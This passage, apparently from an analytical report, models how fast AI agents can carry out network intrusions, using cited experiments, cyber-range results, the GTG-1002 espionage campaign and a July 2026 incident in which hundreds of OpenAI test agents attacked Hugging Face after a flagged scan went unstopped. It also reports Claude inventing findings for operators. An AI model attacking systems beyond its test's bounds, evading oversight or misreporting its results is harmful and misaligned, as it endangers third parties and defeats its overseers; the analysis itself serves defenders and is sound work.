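Making inference ten times faster would barely shorten the run with the lowest inference share in Erdem's experiment, but it would make the run at the bottom of the table more than eight times as fast. A defender needs to know the inference share to estimate how much a faster model would speed up an attack.

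Each improvement also reduces the benefit of the next. In the 60% example, inference makes up only 13% of the run after the tenfold speed-up. Another tenfold speed-up would raise the total from 2.17 to 2.46 times the original speed, a further gain of about 13%. Bai and colleagues say that, for agents generally, waiting for tools takes up a growing share of the time as models become faster. Inference shares measured with the slower models of 2025 may therefore overstate what faster inference would save today, unless the newer models also write longer replies.

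#### A rough check

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* provides measurements for a rough check of the law. The smallest Qwen model it tested generated 127 tokens per second, and the largest generated 70. Model time per step was 2.4 seconds for the small model and 4.5 seconds for the large one, so the small model was 1.9 times as fast. Inference took 45% of the large model's run time, so the predicted speed-up from switching to the small model is 1.27. The measured speed-up was smaller, at 1.18, with the small model completing 7.2 steps a minute and the large one 6.1.

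The likely reason is that the two models gave their tools different work. The figures imply about 5.8 seconds of tool time per step for the small model and 5.4 for the large one, but these are only roughly comparable because the figures are medians. Amdahl's law assumes that only inference time changes, but a different model may also choose slower commands or need more steps, and either can cancel some of the time saved.

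#### Faster generation is not always faster inference

In the formula, *s* refers to the whole inference delay, although providers often describe a model's speed in tokens per second. The median Codex reply discussed earlier took 6.1 seconds, of which 3.1 passed before the first token. Generating the tokens ten times as fast would shorten the reply to 3.4 seconds, making inference only 1.8 times as fast. A run that is 60% inference would then be 1.4 times as fast overall, compared with 2.2 times if the whole inference delay fell to a tenth.

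The benefit of faster generation depends on the agent. Yuan and colleagues found that generation took 91 to 98.6% of model time when the cache worked well, so their agents would gain almost the full benefit. For the desktop agents Abhyankar and colleagues tested, most of the delay in planning, reflection and judging came from processing the prompt, which included the screenshots from all previous steps. Those agents would gain more from shorter prompts or better caching.

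#### Reducing the wait for tools

The same reasoning applies to tool time. If an agent could run all of its tool calls during inference, the run would take only as long as the inference. Bai and colleagues calculate a maximum speed-up of 1.58 for BrowseComp in this case. Their system, which starts predicted tool calls early, reduced the median time per question on GAIA from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, a speed-up of 1.11. Tools took 19% of the time on GAIA, so the maximum there would have been about 1.23.

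Part of the shortfall comes from wrong predictions and part from tools that run longer than the reasoning they could overlap with. Slow questions gained somewhat more, with the 95th percentile falling from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. When inference already runs alongside tools, *f* should include only the inference that still delays the run. Otherwise, *f* would overstate the time that faster inference saves.

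### From 20 to 1,800 attempts a minute

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* estimates a much larger benefit from fast decisions. An agent that takes 3 seconds to decide on its next attempt completes 20 attempts in a minute, according to the paper, while one that takes 33 milliseconds completes 1,800. The 33-millisecond figure comes from the published specifications of Laya, a small model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and was not measured in a penetration test.

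This arithmetic is correct only if decisions account for all of the elapsed time. If the target needs one second to answer and the agent waits for each answer, an attempt takes 4 seconds with the slow model and 1.033 seconds with the fast one, or 15 and 58 attempts a minute. Attempts are only 3.9 times as fast although decisions are about 90 times as fast, which is consistent with Amdahl's law for a process that spends 75% of its time on decisions with the slow model. The table repeats the calculation for other response times.

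| Target's response time | Attempts per minute, 3 s per decision | Attempts per minute, 33 ms per decision | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,818 | 91 |
| 0.1 seconds | 19 | 451 | 23 |
| 1 second | 15 | 58 | 3.9 |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| 30 seconds | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The paper acknowledges that in its example of 50 attempts, once faster inference cuts decision time from 100 seconds to 1.65, the network round trip to the target takes most of the time. The comparison also assumes that the slower agent asks its model before every attempt. A batched script making attempts one after another would make 60 a minute against a target that takes one second to answer, slightly more than the agent with the 33-millisecond model.

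Fast decisions still help when each attempt must depend on the previous answer and the target responds quickly. The paper also lists cases in which an opportunity lasts only milliseconds. In those cases, a slow decision can make the attempt fail, and a calculation of total time does not include that effect.

A model such as Laya could replace only some of the calls in a run. The paper's test software uses this kind of model to choose which specialist agents to start, select the next attempt from a list, judge results and grade their severity. Reconnaissance and writing new commands still need a language model. For a whole penetration test, *f* would therefore be the share of time spent on the replaceable decisions, a figure the paper does not report.

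The paper's only measured comparison is between one run with and one run without Jev, a different decision model that takes about a quarter of a second per request according to its published specifications. The run without Jev took 32 minutes 12 seconds and found 10 of the 13 planted weaknesses. The run with Jev took 26 minutes 53 seconds, about 1.2 times as fast, and found 9. With only one run of each kind, these differences could be due to chance. The paper suggests that Jev saved time by removing irrelevant agents before they started, which would have reduced the work.

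## Why quick steps can add up to a slow intrusion

Step latency alone does not determine how long an intrusion takes, because agents need very different numbers of steps to reach the same goal. For one agent working in series:

**Elapsed time = number of serial steps × mean working time per step + waits**

Working time here means step latency without any wait before the next step, so the formula counts each wait only once. The formula must use the mean because the median can be low even when a few steps take very long. In the TraceLab logs, the median tool time is 0.1 seconds and the mean is 16.7 seconds. For 600 steps, total tool time would be one minute if calculated from the median, but 2.8 hours from the mean.

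### Faster steps or fewer steps

In this invented example, two agents attack the same network and neither has to wait between steps.

| Agent | Working time per step | Serial steps | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 600 | 100 minutes |
| B | 26 seconds | 120 | 52 minutes |

Agent A is 2.6 times as fast per step as agent B, but it takes almost twice as long overall because it needs five times as many steps. It would finish first only if it needed fewer than 312 steps, which is 2.6 times agent B's 120. In any pair of agents, the one with quicker steps finishes later when the ratio of their step counts exceeds the ratio of their working times per step.

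To match B, A would have to cut its working time to 5.2 seconds per step or its number of steps to 312. A faster model shortens only the inference in each step, while removing a step also saves its tool time and overhead. Equal waits narrow the relative gap between the agents. If each also waited an hour for a person's approval, A would take 160 minutes and B 112, so A would take 1.4 times as long.

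B's steps might take longer because its model reasons more or its software keeps better records. This extra work saves time only if it removes enough steps. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT, a system for AI penetration testing. In the older one, the open model Kimi K2.5 proposed each command, and a person ran it and returned the output. In the newer one, Claude Opus 4.8 worked without a person. To prevent repeated work, the researchers gave both systems a memory of what the agent had already explored, but this removed no steps.

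On Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, the older system succeeded in every run and needed 2.4 cycles on average, with or without the memory. With the memory, however, the model had to write new entries in every cycle, and its mean reasoning time per cycle rose from 99.3 to 286.6 seconds. Reasoning for a whole run therefore took roughly 11.5 minutes instead of 4. To keep total reasoning time from rising, the memory would have had to cut the average run to 0.83 cycles, which is impossible. (These figures exclude the time spent running commands, which fewer cycles would also have reduced.) A target that takes longer to compromise, with more work to repeat, would be a fairer test of the memory.

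The newer system's memory used fewer resources because ordinary code copied the findings. On Tr0ll, another practice machine, the average number of decisions fell 30%, from 9.0 to 6.3, but run time fell only 8%, from 21.3 to 19.5 minutes, because the average time per decision rose from about 2.4 to 3.1 minutes. Lovelace and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the memory, since there were three runs of each kind and neither kind included repeated work.

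Runs with the same number of decisions can take very different amounts of time. On Metasploitable 2, the newer system always needed three decisions, but its runs without the memory took between 2.2 and 11.5 minutes. Each decision assigns a task that may involve several tool calls, so the number of decisions does not reflect most of the variation in time.

### Where the extra steps come from

An agent that misreads a result can spend many steps on a false lead. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three runs in which the older PentestGPT stalled. In one run on Tr0ll, the model mistook the contents of a decoy file for a password and then spent about ten cycles guessing logins. On a machine called Bob, it spent about six cycles on variations of one failed method of gaining privileges. That run averaged 4.9 minutes of reasoning per cycle, so the six cycles would have taken about 29 minutes, plus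 the time to run the commands.

In the third run, the agent lost context. For roughly the first two thirds, it kept returning to the same login service and the same recording of network traffic, as though it had never analysed them. The software trimmed the conversation to about forty messages, so earlier findings could drop out of the prompt.

Trimming the conversation history keeps prompts short and steps quick, but an agent may have to find the same information again. How much repeated work this causes is hard to measure. In Erdem's 400-run experiment, a file on the server contained a working login for another service. The Qwen model, which kept its whole conversation, reused that login in 57% of its runs. Claude and Gemini, which kept only about five exchanges, never did. But GPT-4o-mini also kept about five, and it reused the login in 49% of its runs. Claude and Gemini started guessing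 passwords before they had read the file, so the order of the attack may have mattered as much as the length of the history.

An agent can also use up its steps without repeating a task. Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer PentestGPT with Claude Opus 5 three times against Enigma, a practice machine that requires a longer chain of actions. All three runs reached the limit of 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. Each run contained 56 to 59 tasks, of which 24 to 26 listed what the target offered and 27 to 32 tested it. The final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation. No task had the same objective as an earlier one, although the agent returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run. It kept dividing the problem into smaller pieces, which a check for repeated tasks would not have detected.

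Some steps send no command. Erdem's software told the model to move on when three replies in a row began identically, or when the model stayed in the same exploitation phase for three steps. Each correction used up one of the 25 passes allowed in a run. The corrections probably saved more passes than they used by cutting dead ends short, so an agent without them might need more steps.

Other steps come after the agent has reached its goal. In 49 of its runs, GPT-4o-mini had already exploited all three services but kept working until it reached the limit. Those extra steps add to the elapsed time if it is measured to the end of the run rather than to the third exploit. Qwen, by contrast, declared the attack complete too early in 52 runs. Its runs averaged 11.8 steps, compared with 24.0 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 25 of them exploited all three services, compared with 56 for GPT-4o-mini.

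### Retrying a command, changing the approach, starting again

After a failure, an agent may repeat the command, look for another approach or restart the whole attempt. These responses take very different amounts of time. The times below are invented and assume agent A's 10 seconds per step.

| Kind of retry | What changes | What the agent keeps | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retried command | Nothing, or a detail such as a path or user name | Its access and findings | 1 step, 10 seconds |
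| Changed approach | The method, or the part of the network under attack | Its access and findings | 40 steps, about 7 minutes |
| Restarted run | The whole attempt begins again | Nothing, unless the software saved its findings | 600 steps, 100 minutes |

Lovelace and colleagues do not count a new user name, path, word list or command option as a different approach. By this rule, an agent that tries one login method with 50 user names has retried a command 49 times without changing its approach. Applying the rule takes judgement, because two commands that look different can be versions of the same approach.

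Erdem's analysis automatically counted a recovery whenever a new command followed one that had timed out or that the software had blocked, whether or not the new command worked. Gemini recovered almost every time by this measure. But changing a single option would have counted as a recovery, so the score does not measure how often Gemini abandoned a failing approach.

The software's handling of errors can turn a brief delay into a lost run. During Erdem's experiment, 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Each failed call took only about half a second, but the software did not wait and retry after this type of error, and from the third pass onwards it ended the run. The overload cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and waiting and retrying might have saved many of them.

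The newer PentestGPT stores its progress outside the model. When the Enigma runs used up the provider's allowance, Lovelace and colleagues could resume them later from the stored record. The pause added to the elapsed time, but the agent did not have to repeat its earlier steps.

### Expected time to the first success

Suppose an attacker restarts after every failed run until one succeeds, and each run has the same probability *p* of success regardless of earlier runs. Let *S* be the mean length of a successful run and *F* the mean length of a failed one.

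Call the expected total time *T*. With probability *p*, the first run succeeds and takes *S*. With probability 1 − *p*, it fails after *F*, and the attacker is back at the beginning with an expected time of *T* still to go. This gives:

*T* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)(*F* + *T*)

Solving for *T* gives:

**Expected time = S + F(1 − p) / p**

The term (1 − *p*) / *p* is the average number of failed runs before the first success. The next table uses invented run lengths of 2 hours for a success and 3 hours for a failure. Its last column shows the effect of halving the length of every run.

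| Success rate *p* | Average failed runs | Expected time | Expected time with runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Raising the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the expected time from 9 hours to 4, while doubling the speed cuts it to 4.5 hours. Doubling the success rate saves more time than doubling the speed does whenever failed runs last longer than successful ones.

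Individual attacks can take much less or much more than the expected time. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding by the second run, within 5 hours. But there is a 17% chance that the first five runs all fail, in which case success takes at least 17 hours.

The formula is equivalent to the mean length of all runs divided by *p*. For Erdem's experiment, the time per success is therefore the total collection time divided by the number of full successes, which are runs where the agent exploited all three services.

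| Model | Steps per run | Minutes per run | Full successes in 100 runs | Steps per success | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 61 | 19 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.2 | 7.4 | 85 | 19 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.8 | 3.3 | 25 | 47 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 12.5 | 56 | 43 | 22.3 |

Qwen and Gemini resemble the invented agents A and B. Qwen's steps took about 17 seconds on average and Gemini's about 28, yet Qwen needed 1.5 times as long per success because so many of its runs failed. These times are approximate because they include pauses of 3 seconds between Qwen's runs and 15 seconds between those of the hosted models, as well as steps after the third exploit, which add most to GPT-4o-mini's total. Claude's time per success is low partly because the overload cut some of its runs short. The 32 most affected runs averaged 3.2 steps,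 compared with 16.1 for successful runs.

### Success rates on cyber ranges

The success rates of 0.3 and 0.6 match results on The Last Ones, the UK institute's range with 32 milestones. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 in AISI's later tests. The institute's posts don't include run times, so the expected times of 9 and 4 hours only illustrate the formula and are not estimates for Mythos Preview.

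Failed attempts could still get far into the network. AISI reported that the model averaged 22 of 32 milestones across its first ten attempts. Three reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. An attempt that stalls halfway may continue until it uses up its token budget, so it could take longer than a successful one.

A small gain in reliability can have a large effect on such a range, because its milestones form what the AI Security Institute calls sequential attack chains. If, as a simplification, an agent has the same independent chance of passing each of the 32 milestones, it needs a 96.3% chance at each one to have a 30% chance of completing the range, and a 98.4% chance at each one to have a 60% chance. With the invented run lengths, that increase of about two percentage points would save 5 hours.

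Ten attempts leave much uncertainty about the success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, which Erdem also uses, so the expected time would be anywhere from about 4 to 27 hours. The interval for 6 in 10, about 31% to 83%, overlaps the interval for 3 in 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range, but AISI later reported 3 in 10. The extra success would reduce the expected time from 14 hours to 9.

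The best models now almost never fail on a newer and harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With *p* near 1, the expected time is close to the length of a successful run. Those runs still took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The run times alone do not show whether the newer model took fewer steps or quicker ones.

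The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for these runs, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than the institute intended. These conditions could have raised the success rate or shortened the runs compared with an attack on a similar company.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Real targets differ, so using an average success rate can give the wrong expected time. Suppose the rate is 0.5 against half of all targets and 0.1 against the other half. The average rate is 0.3, and with the earlier run lengths the formula gives 9 hours. But the expected time is 5 hours for the easier targets and 29 for the harder ones, an average of 17. If the agent can't breach a target, more attempts only add time.

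Repeated runs may also fail for the same reason. Claude's successful runs in Erdem's experiment followed almost the same path for the first nine steps. If a defender had blocked that path, many runs would probably have failed together. One failure there would have suggested that the next run might fail too.

Faults outside the agent can cluster as well. After one of Claude's calls failed because of the overload, the next call in the same run failed about 88% of the time. Claude's success rate against the web service fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, and Erdem attributes the decline to the overload. An attacker who restarted immediately after such a failure would have had a much lower chance of success than average, so waiting for the provider to recover might have been quicker.

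An attacker can carry information, such as a network map or a working password, from one run to the next. This would raise the chance of success or shorten later runs. Erdem's runs shared some information by accident, because one scanning tool reused stored results.

The target can change too. A defender who notices the first attempt may close the weakness or lock an account, making the second attempt harder. The attack may also crash a machine. When this happened to the target in one of the Enigma runs, Lovelace and colleagues continued on a fresh copy. An intruder in a real network has to find another route or wait for the owner to restart the machine.

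### Counting only successful runs

An average over successful runs estimates *S* and leaves out the time spent on failed runs. In the example with a success rate of 0.3, this average would be 2 hours, but the expected time to a success is 9 hours. The error grows as the success rate falls. METR's human task times have a similar bias because they average only the times of people who succeeded.

Averaging all runs together causes a different problem, because a short failure looks like a fast attack. In Erdem's experiment, Claude averaged 11.4 steps per run and Gemini 16.2, but the difference almost vanished when Erdem compared only the runs that exploited all three services. The overload had ended many of Claude's runs after about three steps, which lowered its average. Qwen often stopped early, which lowered its average too, and its difference from Gemini also almost vanished in that comparison.

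A limit on the length of a run also distorts the average. GPT-4o-mini reached the limit in 72 of its runs, and 23 of those had not yet exploited all three services. The recorded length of those 23 runs is the point at which the software stopped them. With more steps, some might have succeeded, which would have raised both *p* and *S*. Others would have kept failing, which would have raised *F*. A test therefore needs to report its limit, the success rate, and the lengths of successful and failed runs.

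Lovelace and colleagues excluded runs that ended because of crashes, refusals by the model, provider limits or a step limit that the agent reached while still making progress. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs on Zero Energy, not counting one that an infrastructure problem cut short. Such exclusions make sense when measuring what a model can do, but a measure of elapsed time should include the hours spent on those runs because an attacker would still lose them.

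News reports sometimes give only the time of the fastest successful run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours" to solve Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that this run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, was the fastest of 12. The median run took almost three times as long.

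### Waiting for people

An agent may also have to wait for a person's decision. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code to do most of the work, but they approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen logins to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to take.

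Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. If the work and the reviews did not overlap, the reviews took about 1% to 14% of the combined time.

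These figures measure how long people worked. Anthropic does not report how long Claude's findings waited for review, and this wait could be much longer than the review itself. Suppose an intrusion has three 2-hour phases, each followed by a 10-minute review. If the operator is always ready, the intrusion takes 6.5 hours. If the findings wait 8 hours each time because the operator is asleep or busy with another target, it takes 30.5 hours. Making the agent twice as fast would shorten that only to 27.5 hours.

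Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that critics have questioned this share. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how long the work took. The campaign peaked at several operations per second, but some of Claude's sessions spanned several days.

Waiting for people slows an intrusion even more when every step needs a person. In the older PentestGPT, the operator had to run each command by hand. The failed run on Bob took 32 cycles and 156 minutes of reasoning. If the operator had needed two minutes per cycle, that would have added 64 minutes, however fast the commands ran.

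Unreliable results create further work for the operators. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims before relying on them. A false claim wasted both the time Claude had spent on it and the time the operators spent checking it.

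## Parallel agents, command rates and elapsed time

When an attacker runs many agents at once, agent time and action rate can rise without changing elapsed time. If ten agents work for an hour and each sends a command every ten seconds, elapsed time is one hour, agent time is ten hours and the action rate is 3,600 commands an hour. Ten more agents would double the agent time and the action rate. Elapsed time would fall only if the new agents took over work that was holding up the attack.

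Total agent or tool time can exceed elapsed time when calls run in parallel. In SyFI TraceLab's public collection of coding logs, Claude Code's shell tool accounts for about 1,247 hours, or 52 days. According to the site, this total adds parallel calls together, so it measures work rather than the length of any session. Adding up an attack's log in the same way could give a total of weeks for activity that took place within a single day.

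### The critical path

Extra agents help with tasks that do not depend on one another. In this hypothetical intrusion, each arrow means that the next task needs the result of the one before:

**Scan 200 machines → find a login on one of them → use it to enter another machine → copy the data there**

Each scan takes one minute and doesn't depend on the others, so 200 agents could run all 200 at the same time. But no agent can use the login until one of them has found it. Finding it takes 10 minutes, entering the other machine takes 5 and copying the data takes 25. The total work is 240 minutes, but the critical path, which is one scan followed by those three tasks, is 41 minutes.

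Two limits apply to any number of agents working at a fixed speed:

**Elapsed time ≥ critical path**

**Elapsed time ≥ total work / number of agents**

The first limit follows from the definition of the critical path. The second holds because ten agents can do at most ten minutes of work in a minute. The next table gives, in minutes, both limits for the example and the time the intrusion would take if one agent did everything after the scans.

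| Agents | Critical path | Total work / agents | Actual elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 240 | 240 |
| 4 | 41 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 | 41 | 24 | 60 |
| 50 | 41 | 4.8 | 44 |
| 200 | 41 | 1.2 | 41 |

The actual time can exceed both limits because all but one agent are idle for the last 40 minutes. Going from one agent to ten saves three hours, while going from ten to 200 saves only 19 more minutes.

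Step latency on the critical path therefore matters more when the attacker has many agents. Halving the time of the three later tasks would save 20 minutes in either case, which is 8% of the elapsed time for a single agent and almost half for 200.

However, the total work in a search is not fixed. A single agent could also finish in 41 minutes if it happened to scan the right machine first and recognised it. With more agents, an early find depends less on luck.

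A system with several agents may do little in parallel. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes an attack on at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina, which the American security company CrowdStrike investigated. One agent, Supervisor, decided what to do, and another, Executor, did it. If each waits for the other's result, the pair works in series, like one agent with longer steps. The attackers could have run a separate pair against each institution, since the intrusions did not depend on one another. They could then have breached more institutions per day, but no single intrusion would have been faster.

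### What a command rate reveals

Action rate, latency and the number of busy agents are linked by a simple relation, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

**Agents working at once = action rate × latency per action**

The average number of agents at work equals the average command rate multiplied by the average latency per command, all measured over the same period. If an agent takes 12 seconds per command and the target receives five commands a minute, an average of one agent is at work. At 50 commands a minute, the average is ten. When one step sends several commands, the latency per command is the step latency divided by the number of commands.

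CrowdStrike estimates that AI agents can run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person, according to the Russian news report *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. That is an average of one command every 2.4 seconds, but the report does not specify whether a single agent reaches this rate or several slower agents reach it together.

| Arrangement | Step latency | Commands per step | Agents working at once |
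|---|---|---|---|
| One fast agent | 2.4 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Several slower agents | 12 seconds | 1 | 5 |
| Many slow agents | 60 seconds | 1 | 25 |
| One slow agent that writes scripts | 60 seconds | 25 | 1 |

Step latency differs by a factor of 25 between the top and bottom rows, although the target would receive the same number of commands per hour in both cases. An investigator cannot work out the latency from the command rate without also knowing the number of agents and the batch size.

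CrowdStrike's other figure comes from a real intrusion by VAULT PANDA, a group that CrowdStrike (2026) links to China. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), Adam Meyers, the company's head of intelligence, says that an agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, which is one every 3.2 seconds, or about 1,140 an hour. SiliconANGLE's video channel was a paid media partner of the CrowdStrike event where Meyers spoke. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (2026) mentions more than 1,100 commands but gives the time only as "within minutes", which could suggest a much faster rate.

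A single agent could have done this, as Meyers's account suggests, but only if the model was fast or sent several commands per reply. The median Codex reply takes 6.1 seconds, so an agent that sends one command per reply cannot exceed 590 commands an hour, even if the commands finish instantly. It would need to send about two commands per reply to match VAULT PANDA. A model that decides in 1.5 to 3 seconds, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the penetration tests described earlier, could reach 1,200 to 2,400 commands an hour if they finished instantly. Any command that took several seconds would lower that rate.

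Neither rate measures progress. The 1,100 commands might include hundreds of wrong password guesses or file listings. Meyers adds that CrowdStrike watched the agent learn as it went, so some commands probably corrected earlier mistakes, but he does not say how many succeeded. The 58 minutes is less informative because the article does not specify which events mark its start and end.

Comparing the agents' command rate with a person's also doesn't show which would finish sooner. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60 commands an hour, the agents issue commands 25 to 63 times as fast. But a person who writes one script to check 500 machines has issued one command, while an agent that checks them separately has issued 500. The agent would have a much higher command rate and might still finish later.

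### Several attempts at once

Parallel agents can also repeat the whole attack instead of dividing it. If each of *k* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

At a success rate of 0.3, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the attacker has about a 97% chance of at least one success. The table uses the same invented run lengths as the earlier example of serial retries, 2 hours for a success and 3 hours for a failure. It also assumes that the attacker stops every run at the first success and starts a new batch if all of them fail.

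| Attempts at once | Chance that a batch succeeds | Expected elapsed time | Expected agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9.0 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 2 | 51% | 4.9 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 5 | 83% | 2.6 hours | 13.0 hours |
| 10 | 97% | 2.1 hours | 20.9 hours |

Running ten attempts at once cuts the expected elapsed time by more than three quarters but more than doubles the agent time. Adding more attempts would reduce the elapsed time very little, because a successful run still takes 2 hours.

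When successful runs vary in length, an attacker who runs several agents in parallel only has to wait for the fastest one. An attacker who started all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs together, on identical networks, would have had a result after 5 hours 18 minutes instead of the median 15.4 hours. The 12 agents would have used about 64 hours in total by then. The fastest time would be the right figure for that attacker, though it is misleading for a single agent.

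#### Shared obstacles

Ten agents attacking the same company all meet the same defences. In the earlier example, the success rate is 0.5 against half of all targets and 0.1 against the rest, an average of 0.3. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 99.9% of the time against the easier targets and 65% of the time against the harder ones, or 82.5% overall. If the agents can always breach 30% of targets and never the others, the average is also 0.3, but ten attempts succeed no more often than one.

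#### Shared limits

Agents may also compete for the same service. If a server accepts 60 requests a minute and each of ten agents has to send 600, the ten need 100 minutes, while one agent alone would need 10. The attacker's own hardware can also slow the agents down. Yuan and colleagues measured a slowdown on a shared model server that would have cut the agents' combined output from 450 tokens a second with 15 agents to 250 with 25, if all of them were generating text at once.

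OpenAI reports that heavy traffic from agents in its cyber tests made a shared internal server for software packages unavailable late on 4 July 2026. These agents were in the same series of tests as the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and may have been the same ones. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, after finding signs of a compromise, and restarted the tests on 7 July, so the traffic explains only part of the interruption.

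#### Visibility

More attempts give the defender more chances to notice one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, ten attempts have a 65% chance of raising at least one, and a defender who responds by fixing the weakness they all rely on stops all ten. An alarm only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged a network scan by test agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop.

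#### Coordination

Agents can avoid repeating each other's work by sharing what they find, but writing and reading messages takes steps. In the example with 200 scans, suppose each agent spends two minutes reporting its results and a coordinator needs six seconds to read each report. With 200 agents, the reports add 22 minutes to the critical path, and the intrusion takes 63 minutes. With ten agents, the reports add only 3 minutes, but the intrusion still takes 63 minutes, so the other 190 agents save no time.

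### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

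The roughly 17,600 recovered actions average 163 an hour over the whole campaign. CrowdStrike's estimate of 1,500 commands an hour is about nine times as high, even though hundreds of agents took part in this campaign.

Activity varied widely from day to day around the average. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the hourly rates are adjusted for the shorter first and last days.

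| Day (UTC) | Main activity | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | Preparation outside Hugging Face | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | Access and movement between systems | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | Internal network, use of stolen logins | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | Data theft and clean-up | 1,130 | 79 |

On 11 July, the busiest day, the rate was 320 recovered actions an hour. At 10 seconds per action, a single agent could produce that many by working about 90% of the time. However, METR found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. If 500 agents had worked all day on 11 July, each would have produced an average of one recovered action every 94 minutes.

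The agents probably took many more than 163 actions an hour. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine the agents used, and could retrieve only some of those logs. The recorded rate is therefore a minimum. A victim can also infer little about the number of attackers from a count of actions. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

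#### How long the attack lasted

The Washington Examiner describes a six-day attack, probably counting from 8 to 13 July, when the agents were using the board. But METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also says the agents entered the company's production systems that day. The two spans given earlier, four and a half days for all recovered actions and two and a half days inside the company, differ because the first includes the preparation before 11 July.

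The actions and hours used to calculate a rate have to come from the same period. The three days from 11 July contain 12,699 recovered actions, or about 212 an hour over two and a half days. Dividing all 17,600 actions by two and a half days would give 293 an hour, which is too high because it counts the actions from 9 and 10 July but not the hours from those days.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison reports a much shorter time: the agents gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. According to noze, a stolen login gave them administrator rights at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. If both refer to the same event, Willison's count starts no earlier than 09:43 UTC that day, more than two days after the first recovered action.

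#### Why it still took days

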